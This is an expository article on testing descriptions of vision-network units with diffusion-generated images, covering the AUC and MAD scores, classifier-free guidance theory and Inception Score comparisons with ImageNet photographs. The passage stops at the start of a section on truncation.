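# Prototypical generated images as superstimuli for vision units

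## How generated images are used to test what a vision unit responds to

An image-recognition network turns a picture into a long series of numbers, and only the last few are its answer. Some interpretability research tries to describe the numbers in between. A researcher picks one, looks at which pictures make it large, and writes down a short phrase such as "coffee mugs". One way to check the phrase is to give it to an image generator as a prompt, collect a few dozen pictures, and measure how large the number is for them. But image generators tend to draw things in their most typical form. A very typical coffee mug may produce a larger number than the chipped, badly lit and half-hidden mugs in ordinary photographs, and the phrase can then pass a test that it would have failed on real mugs.

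Such a number is usually called a unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any scalar function of the input as a unit. Examples include a single neuron, the average over one channel of a convolutional network (a channel applies the same small filter at every position of the image), and a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a layer's activity into parts, in the hope that people can interpret them one at a time). The outputs of a classifier are also units, and they are convenient because each has a known label. A unit's description is the words someone attaches to it, and its response is the value it takes on an image.

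A description of what a unit responds to is easy to check when there are labelled photographs that match it. ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which many vision networks train, has a standard set of 1,000 classes, including "coffee mug". But several current methods write descriptions in open vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect can choose among the 20,000 most common English words, and MILAN writes free text, sometimes producing phrases like "white areas" or "similar patterns". Most of these descriptions have no matching set of labelled photographs. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for generating the images instead in *CoSy*, and their procedure is the clearest version of the test.

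### The test in three steps

The tester first generates images from the description. Kopf and colleagues put each description into a fixed prompt, "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and used Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available text-to-image model, to generate 50 images from it. They call these images "prototypical" for the description and consider this an advantage. Here, a prototypical image is one that is close to the typical appearance of its concept and has few unusual attributes.

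Next the tester runs the generated images and a set of control images through the network and records the unit's response to each image. The controls are natural photographs of assorted concepts. For a network trained on ImageNet, Kopf and colleagues took them from ImageNet's validation photographs, which the network had not trained on. Many units produce a grid of values, one for each region of the image, which the tester averages into a single number.

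The last step compares the two lists of responses. If the description is any good, the generated images should produce the larger numbers.

Kopf and colleagues use two scores for the comparison. Write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the responses to the $n$ control images and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the responses to the $m$ generated ones. The first score, the AUC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name that can be safely forgotten), is the share of all control–generated pairs in which the generated image gets the stronger response:

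$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn generated image activates the unit more strongly than a randomly drawn control image. Chance level is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

Suppose three control images give responses of 1, 2 and 3, and two generated images give 2.5 and 5.5. The response of 2.5 exceeds two of the three control responses and 5.5 exceeds all three. The generated image therefore has the higher response in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

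The second score is the Mean Activation Difference, or MAD. It is the gap between the two average responses, measured in standard deviations of the control responses:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

With the same numbers, the generated images average 4, the controls average 2, and the controls' standard deviation is 1. The MAD is 2.

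AUC depends only on the order of the responses and has a maximum, whereas MAD depends on their size and has no upper limit. If the 5.5 in the example were 9.5, the AUC would stay the same, because that image's response was already higher than every control's, but the MAD would double to 4. Exaggerated images can therefore keep raising MAD long after AUC has stopped changing.

### Sufficient and selective

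People are tempted to draw two different conclusions from a high score. One is that the described concept is sufficient, meaning that images showing it generally make the unit respond strongly. The other, stronger conclusion is that the unit is selective for the concept, meaning that it responds strongly to images of the concept and weakly to any image without it.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example in which the two differ. The example uses six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only on pets. Four candidate descriptions of the unit compare as follows.

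| Description | Share of the images showing the concept that activate the unit | Share of the activating images that show the concept |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle column, which Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, shows whether a concept is sufficient to activate the unit. "Dog" is sufficient because every dog activates the unit, but the unit is not selective for dogs because the cat activates it just as well, which lowers the score for "dog" in the last column (recall). Nothing outside the concept "animal" activates the unit, but half of the animals leave it inactive, so "animal" is not sufficient, and the unit can hardly count as selective for animals either. Only "pet" has a perfect score in both columns.

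Claims of sufficiency and selectivity need different evidence. Testing sufficiency requires images that cover nearly the full variety of the concept, and a standard for what counts as a strong response. The average response to mugs may be high even if the unit responds to white mugs photographed from the side but not to mugs seen from above. Testing selectivity also requires images without the concept, especially images of similar objects, such as teacups, jugs and bowls. A unit that responds to anything with a handle will look selective for mugs if few of the control images contain handles.

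An older kind of test starts from the unit: the tester collects the images that activate it most and asks people whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, so a description as broad as "animal" would get a perfect score. Generating images from the description tests most directly whether the concept is enough to activate the unit. Only the control images provide evidence about selectivity, and that evidence is rather weak when they are a broad assortment of photographs.

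A description can get a nearly perfect score on this test while leaving out half of what the unit responds to. Suppose the pet unit responds strongly to all dogs and cats and weakly to everything else, and the tester compares generated dogs with 1,000 control photographs, of which 10 show cats and none show dogs. The unit responds more strongly to every generated dog than to any of the 990 photographs without cats. Even if it responds more strongly to all 10 cats than to any generated dog, the AUC for "dog" is 0.99.

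Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks to test scores for this sort of problem. In the first, they delete a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific, and see whether the score drops as it should. The second check covers the opposite error, a concept that is too general. AUC and MAD both fail these checks, and they advise against relying on either score alone. (Their MAD is the difference between the two averages, without the division by the standard deviation that Kopf and colleagues use, so the result applies only roughly to the Kopf version.) These weaknesses would exist with photographs too, and any effect of generated images on the scores would be in addition to them.

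### Where the generated images come from

Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into pictures and adjusts a network until it can predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise alone. The network predicts which part is noise, the program removes some of that part, and the cycle repeats until a picture is left. The prompt is an extra input at every step and changes the network's prediction, so the same noisy image can become a mug with one prompt and a malamute with another.

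Left at that, the prompt often has too little grip on the picture. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They worked with class labels, and text-to-image models put a written prompt in the same place. During training they blank out the label at random some of the time, so that a single network learns to predict the noise both with a label and without one. At each sampling step the program then asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

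$$\text{guided} = \text{unprompted} + g \times (\text{prompted} - \text{unprompted})$$

The number $g$ is the guidance scale. At $g = 1$ the unprompted terms cancel and leave the ordinary prompted prediction, so there is no guidance. A larger $g$ pushes the prediction past the prompted one, away from the unprompted one. For example, if the unprompted prediction for a pixel is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, the program uses 0.3 at $g = 1$ and 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 at $g = 5$. The next step starts from the resulting picture and exaggerates the prediction again.

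Papers use different notation for guidance, which matters when comparing their numbers. Ho and Salimans write the guided prediction as $(1 + w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, with $w = 0$ for no guidance. This is equivalent to the formula above with $g = 1 + w$, so their strength of 4 is a guidance scale of 5.

Ho and Salimans describe guidance as improving individual pictures while making the set of them less varied. They also wanted to avoid using a classifier, as an earlier method called classifier guidance had done. That method steered each step with the gradient of an image classifier, the direction of change that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wanted label. The resulting pictures did well on quality measures that themselves rely on classifiers, and Ho and Salimans raised the possibility that this was simply because the procedure was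 a kind of adversarial attack. The classifier-free formula contains no such gradient, so following a classifier's gradient during sampling cannot explain why a unit responds unusually strongly to a picture made with it.

### Inflation and superstimulus

Generated images could be "too good" in two ways that are easily confused. One is inflation, a higher average response to generated images of a concept than to photographs of the same concept. The other concerns extreme responses, which inflation doesn't measure. In a check on classifier outputs, Kopf and colleagues saw slightly higher responses to generated images than to photographs of the same class, which would be mild inflation.

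A superstimulus is an image that activates a unit more strongly than any image in a large set of natural images. The word comes from the study of animal behaviour. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and Niko Tinbergen found that they responded more strongly to a red knitting needle with three white bands than to an accurate model of the parent's head. He called such exaggerated objects supernormal stimuli.

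In *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) call a generated image a super stimulus if a vision unit responds to it more strongly than to any of the 1,431,167 images in ImageNet. Their system, XDream, combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. In each round, the generator produces 20 images, and the algorithm keeps and recombines the inputs that produced the images the unit responded to most. After 500 rounds, or 10,000 images, they divide the unit's response to the best image of the last round by its highest response to any ImageNet image. A ratio above 1 means the generated image is a super stimulus. For one output unit of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, the best ImageNet photograph produced a response of 40.55 and the best generated image produced 72.42, a ratio of about 1.8. Xiao and Kreiman report ratios above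 1 for the vast majority of the units they tested.

Whether an image meets this definition depends heavily on the size of the natural set. Xiao and Kreiman estimate that the best of 100 to 10,000 natural images, the range typical of experiments on animals, activates a unit much less than the best image in all of ImageNet. An image that activates a unit more than any of 50 photographs of mugs has therefore passed a much easier test than theirs.

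Inflation of the average response can occur without a superstimulus, and vice versa. Suppose the highest response to any photograph in a large set is 10, and four photographs of mugs produce 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 7. Four generated mugs that produce 8, 8, 9 and 9 inflate the average to 8.5, but none is a superstimulus because none exceeds 10. Four others that produce 2, 3, 4 and 15 include a superstimulus but average only 6, below the photographs' 7. Generators that draw mostly typical mugs seem more likely to produce the first pattern, since leaving out the awkward cases is enough to raise an average, but this would need to be measured.

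XDream's images are also made differently from those in the generate-and-compare test. The unit's own response guides the search, without regard for realism. The image XDream evolved for a "loudspeaker" unit, for example, has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but doesn't depict a realistic one. Optimising an image directly for a unit's response can raise that response even further. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that such images almost always produced responses about ten times those to natural images, even though they had picked the natural images for their strong responses. It is thus well established that a search guided by a unit's response can produce images that drive the unit harder than natural ones. A prompt like "realistic photo of a close up of coffee mug"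 involves no such search, since the generator never receives the unit's response. If mugs made this way still drive the unit harder than photographed ones, the cause must be the prompt and the way the generator depicts mugs, or else the photographs chosen for comparison.

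## How guidance shifts and narrows a class of images

If generated mugs drive a unit harder than photographed ones, guidance is the most obvious cause to examine first, because it exists to make a picture fit its prompt more closely. The usual account describes it as a change in how likely each picture is. Write $p(x)$ for the density of pictures in general, which is high where pictures like $x$ are common, and $p(x|c)$ for the density among pictures that fit the prompt $c$. At guidance scale $g$, on this account, the generator draws its pictures from a density proportional to

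$$p(x|c)^{g}\;p(x)^{1-g}$$

which people often call the tilted density. At $g = 1$ the second factor drops out and the pictures come from the class itself. Above 1 the exponent on $p(x)$ is negative, so a picture gains from being common among mugs and loses from being common among pictures of all kinds.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(x|c)/p(x)$ is proportional to $p(c|x)$, the probability that the picture $x$ belongs to the class $c$, so the tilted density is also proportional to $p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^{g-1}$. This is the distribution of ordinary mugs, reweighted towards those that an ideal classifier would recognise with the most confidence. Ho and Salimans designed the method with an implicit classifier of this kind in mind. If this account is right, a unit whose response rises with the probability that a picture shows a mug should respond more strongly, on average, to guided mugs than to photographed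 ones.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose that a single number $x$ captures everything about a picture. Mugs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and pictures in general follow one with mean 0 and variance 5. (These figures fit together if there are many classes, each with variance 1, whose centres are themselves scattered around 0 with variance 4.) Up to a constant, the logarithm of the tilted density is

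$$-\frac{g\,(x-2)^2}{2}+\frac{(g-1)\,x^2}{10}$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, so the tilted density is again a normal distribution. Collecting the terms gives its precision (one divided by the variance) and its mean:

$$\text{precision}=g-\frac{g-1}{5},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{2g}{\text{precision}}$$

| Guidance scale $g$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
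| 2 | 2.22 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 0.49 |
| 7.5 | 2.42 | 0.40 |
| limit as $g$ grows | 2.50 | 0 |

Guidance moves the average mug image further from pictures in general. It also narrows the spread, and the extreme images nearly disappear at both ends. About 16% of ordinary mug images have an $x$ below 1, but only about 2 in 10,000 guided ones do at $g = 7.5$. The share above 4 falls from 2.3% to about 4 in 100,000.

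For a unit whose response is simply $x$, guidance raises the average response from 2 to 2.42, a fairly mild inflation, but lowers the highest responses. The strongest response among 50 mugs would average about 4.2 for ordinary mugs and only about 3.3 for guided ones. On this account, guidance would inflate average responses while making superstimuli less likely.

The ratio $p(x|c)/p(x)$ is highest at the limit of 2.5, so a picture there is the most likely to belong to the class. Further out, classes centred at 3 or 4 become better guesses. The limit depends on assuming that pictures in general vary more than mugs do. If both had variance 1, the same formulas would give a precision of 1 and a mean of $2g$, so increasing guidance would push mugs outwards indefinitely without narrowing their distribution.

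Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect in two dimensions with three round Gaussian clouds, one for each class. As guidance tilts the density more strongly, each cloud loses its round shape, moves away from the other two and contracts into a smaller region, on the side where a classifier would be most confident. They see this as a simplistic version of what happens on ImageNet, where stronger guidance raises the Inception Score (which rewards confident classification) and reduces variety.

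### What a guided sampler really produces

However, guided generators do not sample from the tilted density. A diffusion model works through a series of noisy pictures, and each step depends on which pictures are likely at that noise level. Sampling from the tilted density would require tilting the density of clean pictures first and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts the density of noisy pictures at each level, which produces a different distribution.

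*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves a simple case exactly, in which pictures in general have mean 0 and variance 2, and the class has mean 0 and variance 1. At $g = 5$ the tilted density has a variance of 0.33. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step produces a variance of 0.22, and a deterministic sampler, whose only randomness is the starting noise, produces 0.06. For large $g$, the noisy sampler has about half the variance of the tilted density. An aside in the paper says about twice, but the paper's formulas give half. The deterministic sampler's variance halves each time $g$ increases by 1.

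The same method solves the mug example. With perfect predictions, the deterministic sampler produces a normal distribution with

$$\text{s.d.}=5^{-(g-1)/2},\qquad \text{mean}=2g\cdot\text{s.d.}\cdot\int_0^1(1+4u^2)^{(g-1)/2}\,du$$

At $g = 5$ the mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 0.04, compared with 2.38 and 0.49 for the tilted density. The mean peaks at about 2.8 when $g$ is around 3, then falls slowly back towards 2.5. The table above therefore understates both the shift and the narrowing for this sampler, and the average guided mug overshoots the point where class membership is most certain. A standard deviation of 0.04 would mean almost identical pictures, and real guided generators produce more variety than that. The example is a much more reliable guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

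*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of the tilted density failing to describe guided samples. In the example, two classes occupy separate intervals with a gap between them. Every picture in the target class's interval belongs to that class, so $p(c|x)$ is 1 throughout the interval and tilting changes nothing, whatever the value of $g$. Yet guided samples crowd towards the end of the interval farthest from the other class. The cause is again the noise. At high noise levels the two classes overlap, so a noisy picture of the target class might still belong to the other one, and guidance pushes it away from that other class. By the time the noise is low enough to separate the classes, the picture has already moved.

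Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this happens whenever guidance is strong enough. With $w = g - 1$, the probability that a sample lands outside a band at the far end of the interval decreases exponentially as $w$ increases. The band narrows extremely slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln w}$, which is still about 0.27 when $w$ is a million. The theorem shows where samples end up in the limit, but gives very little information about how far they have moved at a guidance scale of 7.5.

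When the classes are normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, they have no outer boundary to stop the samples. Chidambaram and colleagues show that for large $w$ nearly all samples end up beyond $\sqrt{w}$. With $w = 100$, nearly all samples are beyond 10, whereas the tilted density peaks at about 2.5.

All of this assumes perfect predictions. When predictions are imperfect, strong guidance can push samples out of the class. In the two-interval example, a sample's path first overshoots the end of the interval, passes through noisy pictures that hardly ever occur in training, and then comes back. A network's predictions in that region can be badly wrong without raising its average error much. For any nonzero level of average error, Chidambaram and colleagues construct a case in which strong enough guidance leaves the sample outside the range of real pictures. They suggest that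 this explains the distorted images produced at very high guidance scales. A unit's response to such an image could be stronger or weaker, so inflation may not keep growing with $g$.

### Typical images and extreme images

Kopf and colleagues call their generated images prototypical, which suggests the middle of a class, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues use "archetypes" for images at its extreme, far from other classes. The mug furthest from other classes has exaggerated versions of the features that separate mugs from bowls and glasses, such as an oversized handle, and may be a rare sort of mug.

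For a unit that responds to handles, a set of typical mugs would raise the average response by leaving out mugs with hidden or broken handles, but the response would stay within the range produced by good photographs. Mugs with oversized handles could push the response above that range.

The kind of image guidance produces depends largely on where the other classes lie. In the case Bradley and Nakkiran solved, the class sits exactly in the middle of pictures in general, so guidance doesn't move the mean, and the samples contract around the most typical picture. In the two-interval example, the only other class is on one side, and the samples move to the opposite edge. The mugs in the table are an intermediate case, with many classes on one side and a few on the other. Their samples settle half a standard deviation beyond the class average.

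In *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on two classes laid out on a grid in the plane. Guidance removed outliers, and the samples gathered in the centre of the data. Regions on a grid tend to have neighbours on several sides, which may be why the samples did not move toward an outer edge. Tang and colleagues describe guided pictures as more canonical, and they complain that these pictures often have over-saturated colours and overly simple content.

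Real pictures vary in thousands of ways, and a concept can be average in some and extreme in others. Mugs, for example, are ordinary in brightness but unusual in having handles. Guidance could therefore produce a mug with typical brightness but an exaggerated handle.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which guidance both shifts and narrows a class. A single Gaussian represents pictures in general, because a generator's unprompted predictions are coarse. The class consists of several sub-types, all equally far from the overall centre. For mugs, these might be white mugs seen from the side, mugs seen from above, and so on. Guidance multiplies each sub-type's distance from the overall centre by $g$, which exaggerates whatever makes the sub-type distinctive. It also concentrates the samples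 around the picture that the guided sampler produces when the starting noise is zero everywhere. Pfrommer and colleagues call this picture prototypical. In their one-dimensional version, sub-types at −3 and 3 end up slightly inside −9 and 9 at $g = 3$.

However large $g$ gets, the weighting around the prototypical picture never becomes narrower than a single sub-type. The spread shrinks to nothing in the mug example but not here, because Pfrommer and colleagues assume that each sub-type has the same variance as pictures in general.

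They tested the model on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on a larger text-to-image model called FLUX-Klein-9B, and on class-labelled ImageNet generators that they trained themselves. Stronger guidance moved each cluster of samples further from the average unprompted picture, in the direction of that cluster, and caused no net movement along randomly chosen directions. For FLUX-Klein-9B they also picked prompts whose unguided samples split almost evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in either of two colours. They generated samples from the same 512 starting noises at each guidance scale and had a vision-language model sort the results. The share that matched the prototypical picture grew with guidance, but some of the other kind remained even at high scales. (Starting from zero noise often gave pictures full of artefacts, so in practice they used noise without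 its coarse structure.)

For a mug unit, it should hardly matter if most of the mugs face left. Exaggerated sub-type features are more likely to matter, and in this model they grow in proportion to $g$.

### Away from the doubtful cases

A classifier would have little trouble recognising either a typical mug or an extreme one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, prove a version of this for classes that are Gaussian clouds. They compare guided and unguided samples that start from the same noise, and measure confidence as the probability that the finished sample belongs to the intended class. Guidance never lowers this confidence, which tends to 1 as guidance increases without limit. The proof requires that the clouds are all round and of equal size, and that their centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions from some common point. The condition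 on the centres is unnecessary when there are only two classes.

Their result on variety needs fewer assumptions. For the deterministic sampler, guided samples have an entropy (a measure of spread) no higher than that of unguided ones, wherever the centres lie. The result doesn't give the size of any reduction.

Wu and colleagues show why the condition on the centres matters by placing three classes in a line and guiding towards the middle one. With mild guidance, the later sampling steps draw samples towards the centre of that class, but strong guidance with fixed-size steps splits them into two groups. A user who increases guidance to get a more typical member of that class could therefore get two atypical kinds instead.

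Confidence also doesn't measure everything that guidance does to a class. In the two-interval example, guidance moves the samples a long way, but confidence can't rise because it is already 1 for every unguided sample.

In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) trained small diffusion models on one-dimensional data with two classes, centred at −1 and 1, and traced the paths that samples take from noise to data. Without guidance, the samples move to their class along nearly straight paths. Guidance bends the paths away from 0, the boundary between the classes, and the bend is already pronounced at $g = 2.5$. Zhao and Schwing conclude that guidance works by steering samples away from regions where classes are hard to tell apart.

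They also ran the older method, classifier guidance, with a linear classifier that was poorly suited to the task. Even at a guidance scale of 1, a fair number of the samples meant for one class landed in the other. Guidance thus pushes samples toward the class as the classifier represents it, even if that representation is wrong. Zhao and Schwing report a similar dependence for classifier-free guidance.

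On this view, the mugs missing from a generated set are mainly ambiguous ones that could pass for bowls or vases. Leaving them out can inflate a mug unit's average response even if none of the generated mugs are exaggerated. It also removes the images most likely to show that a mug can be present without activating the unit.

### Guidance as a repair for missing variance

In the accounts so far, guidance distorts a class that the generator would otherwise reproduce faithfully. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite view in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, that guidance restores something the generator had lost.

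A very noisy picture could have come from many different clean ones, and training teaches the network to predict their average. The average of many possible mugs, for example, is a blurry mug. Across many noisy inputs, these averages vary less than real pictures do. Backour and colleagues therefore choose the guidance scale $g$ to restore the missing variance. They add noise to real pictures, record the network's prompted and unprompted predictions, and solve a quadratic equation to find the $g$ at which the guided predictions have the same variance as the real pictures.

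The rule gives a scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with the published 7.5, and 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 4.5. Across eleven models that generate images, video, audio, human motion or simulated worlds, the rule's scales fall in nearly the same order as the published ones (rank correlation 0.96). This is impressive for a rule with nothing to tune. The tilted density offers no comparable prediction because it gives no reason to prefer one value of $g$ over another.

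Backour and colleagues also have evidence against the idea that guidance simply strengthens the prompt. Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes a model's prediction away from that of a smaller or less trained version of the same model. It improves the pictures even when both versions receive the same prompt, which leaves no difference in prompting to amplify. According to Backour and colleagues, Karras and colleagues explained this as error correction, in which the weaker model makes the same mistakes as the stronger one, only larger, and moving away from it cancels them. But guided predictions of the clean picture are less accurate, which is evidence against that explanation. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance at the published scale increases the prediction error at every step, by up to a factor of four.

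Their own explanation starts from the errors. Two networks trained on different samples of pictures will miss the true average by different random amounts, and these errors scatter in the same directions as the possible clean pictures do, but less widely. Suppose the stronger network has in effect averaged $m_1$ clean pictures for a given noisy input and the weaker one $m_0$. The guided prediction then has the full spread of the possible clean pictures when

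$$\frac{g^2}{m_1}+\frac{(1-g)^2}{m_0}=1$$

For example, if $m_1 = 100$ and $m_0 = 25$, the solution is $g \approx 5.3$. The guided prediction has the right average and amount of variation, so it looks more like one sharp mug than a blend of many.

The equation also has a negative solution, which would mean that guidance can work in reverse, moving the weaker model away from the stronger. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a model trained on different pictures. Guiding either model away from the other improved the results on two standard measures, which is hard to explain as error correction. The same happened when they paired Stable Diffusion 2.1 with each of these models, but not with some other pairs, and they leave open why.

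Backour and colleagues explain how guidance can restore variance and still make a set of pictures less varied. In their account, a generator uses the same two networks for every picture. The networks' errors are random from one training run to the next, but they are fixed after training, and similar noisy pictures get similar errors. Guidance enlarges this shared error and pushes all the samples in a neighbourhood towards the same clean picture, whereas independent errors would have scattered them. To check that this is enough to cause the loss of variety, they took an exact sampler for a mixture of ten Gaussian clusters and replaced its independent noise with a single fixed pattern shared by all samples. As they made the pattern smoother, the samples concentrated in fewer clusters, much as they did under stronger guidance with real networks.

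In this case, which clusters survive depends on the particular pair of networks, and the surviving clusters need not be especially typical or far from other classes. A mug unit might respond more strongly to them than to ordinary mugs, depending on the generator, but there would be no general reason for its average response to exceed its average for photographs.

The tilted density and variance matching also imply different results for unguided pictures. If guidance tilts a faithful class, unguided mugs should produce about the same responses as photographed ones, and guided mugs should produce higher responses. If guidance repairs blurry predictions, unguided mugs should tend to produce lower responses than photographed ones, and guidance should raise them toward the level of photographs. The response rises with $g$ in both cases, so an experiment needs photographs as well as guided and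 unguided pictures to tell the two apart.

Variance matching probably explains only part of guidance's effect. Backour and colleagues say their model leaves out the information in the prompt, which may add a separate push towards the prompt. Their measurements on a small ImageNet generator suggest when each effect dominates. At high noise, early in sampling, the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions is almost entirely information about the label. Guidance limited to that range worsened FID, a standard measure of the distance between sets of generated and real images. At lower noise, the difference is smaller than the network's own error, and guidance improved FID by 4 to 10%. A constant guidance scale covers both ranges, so an ordinary guided picture probably gets some exaggeration of its class early on and some repair later.

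The guidance scales that people use seem to be higher than needed to correct the generator's errors, at least as measured by FID. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, generated pictures as a set are closest to real ones at $g = 1.6$, with an FID of 13.4. At the published scale of 4.5, the FID rises to 20.6. Yet in an informal blind comparison with 41 raters, people preferred pictures made at 4.14 to pictures made at 1.6.

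## Guided ImageNet samples and a classifier's confidence

In the 2022 paper that introduced classifier-free guidance, Ho and Salimans generated pictures of ImageNet classes at a range of guidance scales and scored them with an ImageNet classifier. They wanted to show that the method worked, but their sweep can also serve as an early experiment on how a trained network's output units respond to guided pictures. Their generator is dated by 2026 standards, since it took class labels and drew pictures only 128 pixels wide, while current ones take written prompts and draw much larger pictures. However, its pictures can be compared with ImageNet's photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

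They generated 50,000 images at each guidance scale from $g = 1$ to $g = 5$, with 256 denoising steps per image, and computed the FID (distance from real images, so lower is better) and the Inception Score.

### What the Inception Score measures

The score uses the class probabilities that the Inception network, an ImageNet classifier, assigns to each picture. Write $p(y|x)$ for its probabilities for picture $x$ and $p(y)$ for their average over all the pictures. Then

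$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for one picture are from the average ones. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite this as

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over all pictures, which is highest when the pictures cover all classes evenly. $H(y|x)$ is the entropy of the class probabilities for each picture, averaged over all pictures, which is zero if the classifier is always certain. With 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000.

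A classifier that splits its probability equally among $k$ classes has an entropy of $\ln k$. If the 1,000 classes are equally represented, then $H(y) = \ln 1000$, and the classifier typically splits its probability among the equivalent of $k = 1000/\mathrm{IS}$ classes. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from this formula; Ho and Salimans did not measure them.

| Guidance scale $g$ | FID | Inception Score | Equally likely classes |
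|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.3 | 82 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 | 6.3 |
| 1.4 | 2.5 | 183 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 377 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 | 2.4 |

(The text of the paper describes FID as decreasing while the Inception Score increases. This looks like a slip, because its own table shows FID rising steadily from $g = 1.3$ onwards.)

Without guidance, the classifier is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely classes, and at $g = 5$ among about 2.4. If the predictions cover the classes unevenly, the true numbers are lower. Because these numbers are averages, 2.4 could mean that the classifier is mildly unsure about every picture, or that it is certain about half of them and hesitates among 5.6 classes for the rest. An uneven effect is quite plausible. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reports that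 strengthening classifier guidance, an older method, changed some pictures drastically and left others almost unchanged.

The score is also computed without the label given to the generator. If the label was "mug", a picture that the classifier confidently calls a bowl counts as much as one it confidently calls a mug.

### Where generated pictures overtake photographs

*Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) reports an Inception Score of 148.2 for the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set at the same size, 128×128. This is equivalent to the classifier dividing its probability evenly among 6.7 classes. Unguided pictures score far lower, and pictures made at $g = 1.2$ are still below the photographs, at 133. At $g = 1.3$ the generated pictures score higher than the photographs, and at $g = 5$ they score nearly three times as high.

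The exact crossing point is uncertain because the two scores come from different papers. Barratt and Sharma found that switching between two implementations of the same Inception network changed the score of the same photographs by 3.5%. The lead is only 7% at $g = 1.3$, but it is 24% at $g = 1.4$, which is much less likely to be due to a difference in implementation.

Image size affects the score far more than the implementation does. The same photographs score 59.1 at 64×64 and 225.9 at 256×256, because a classifier can identify an object more confidently when the image shows more detail. Some work on image generators quotes a score of 233 for real images, which was probably measured at 256×256 because it is close to 225.9. The small generated images exceed even 233 at $g = 1.7$, where they score 249.

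Barratt and Sharma report a much lower score for validation photographs, about 64, averaged over ten groups of 5,000. Each group probably held only about 100 of the classes, which would keep its score below about 100 and explain the low average. They also report an average entropy of 1.97 bits per photograph, equivalent to 3.9 classes, or a score of about 255 with all classes equally represented. That agrees fairly well with the other figures for large photographs.

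Ho and Salimans ran the same sweep at 64×64. In their best version, unguided pictures score 54, slightly below the photographs' 59, but generated pictures outscore the photographs once $g$ reaches 1.1. At $g = 5$ they score 260, so the classifier is more confident about these small pictures than about photographs with sixteen times as many pixels.

At both sizes, unguided pictures score lower than photographs, and FID is best near the guidance level where the scores match. This fits the idea that a little guidance restores what the generator had lost, while more of it exaggerates. The scores don't show what was lost, since malformed objects and blurry averages would both lower them. Where little needs restoring, guidance should only do harm, and Zhao and Schwing found something like this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Their generator's FID worsened from 1.85 without guidance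 to 5.1 at $g = 1.75$ and 16.3 at $g = 4$. They attribute this to the ten classes being easy to tell apart.

Guidance scales aren't exactly comparable between generators, but text-to-image models commonly use scales of 4 to 7.5, far above 1.3.

### Truncation, an earlier way to the same result

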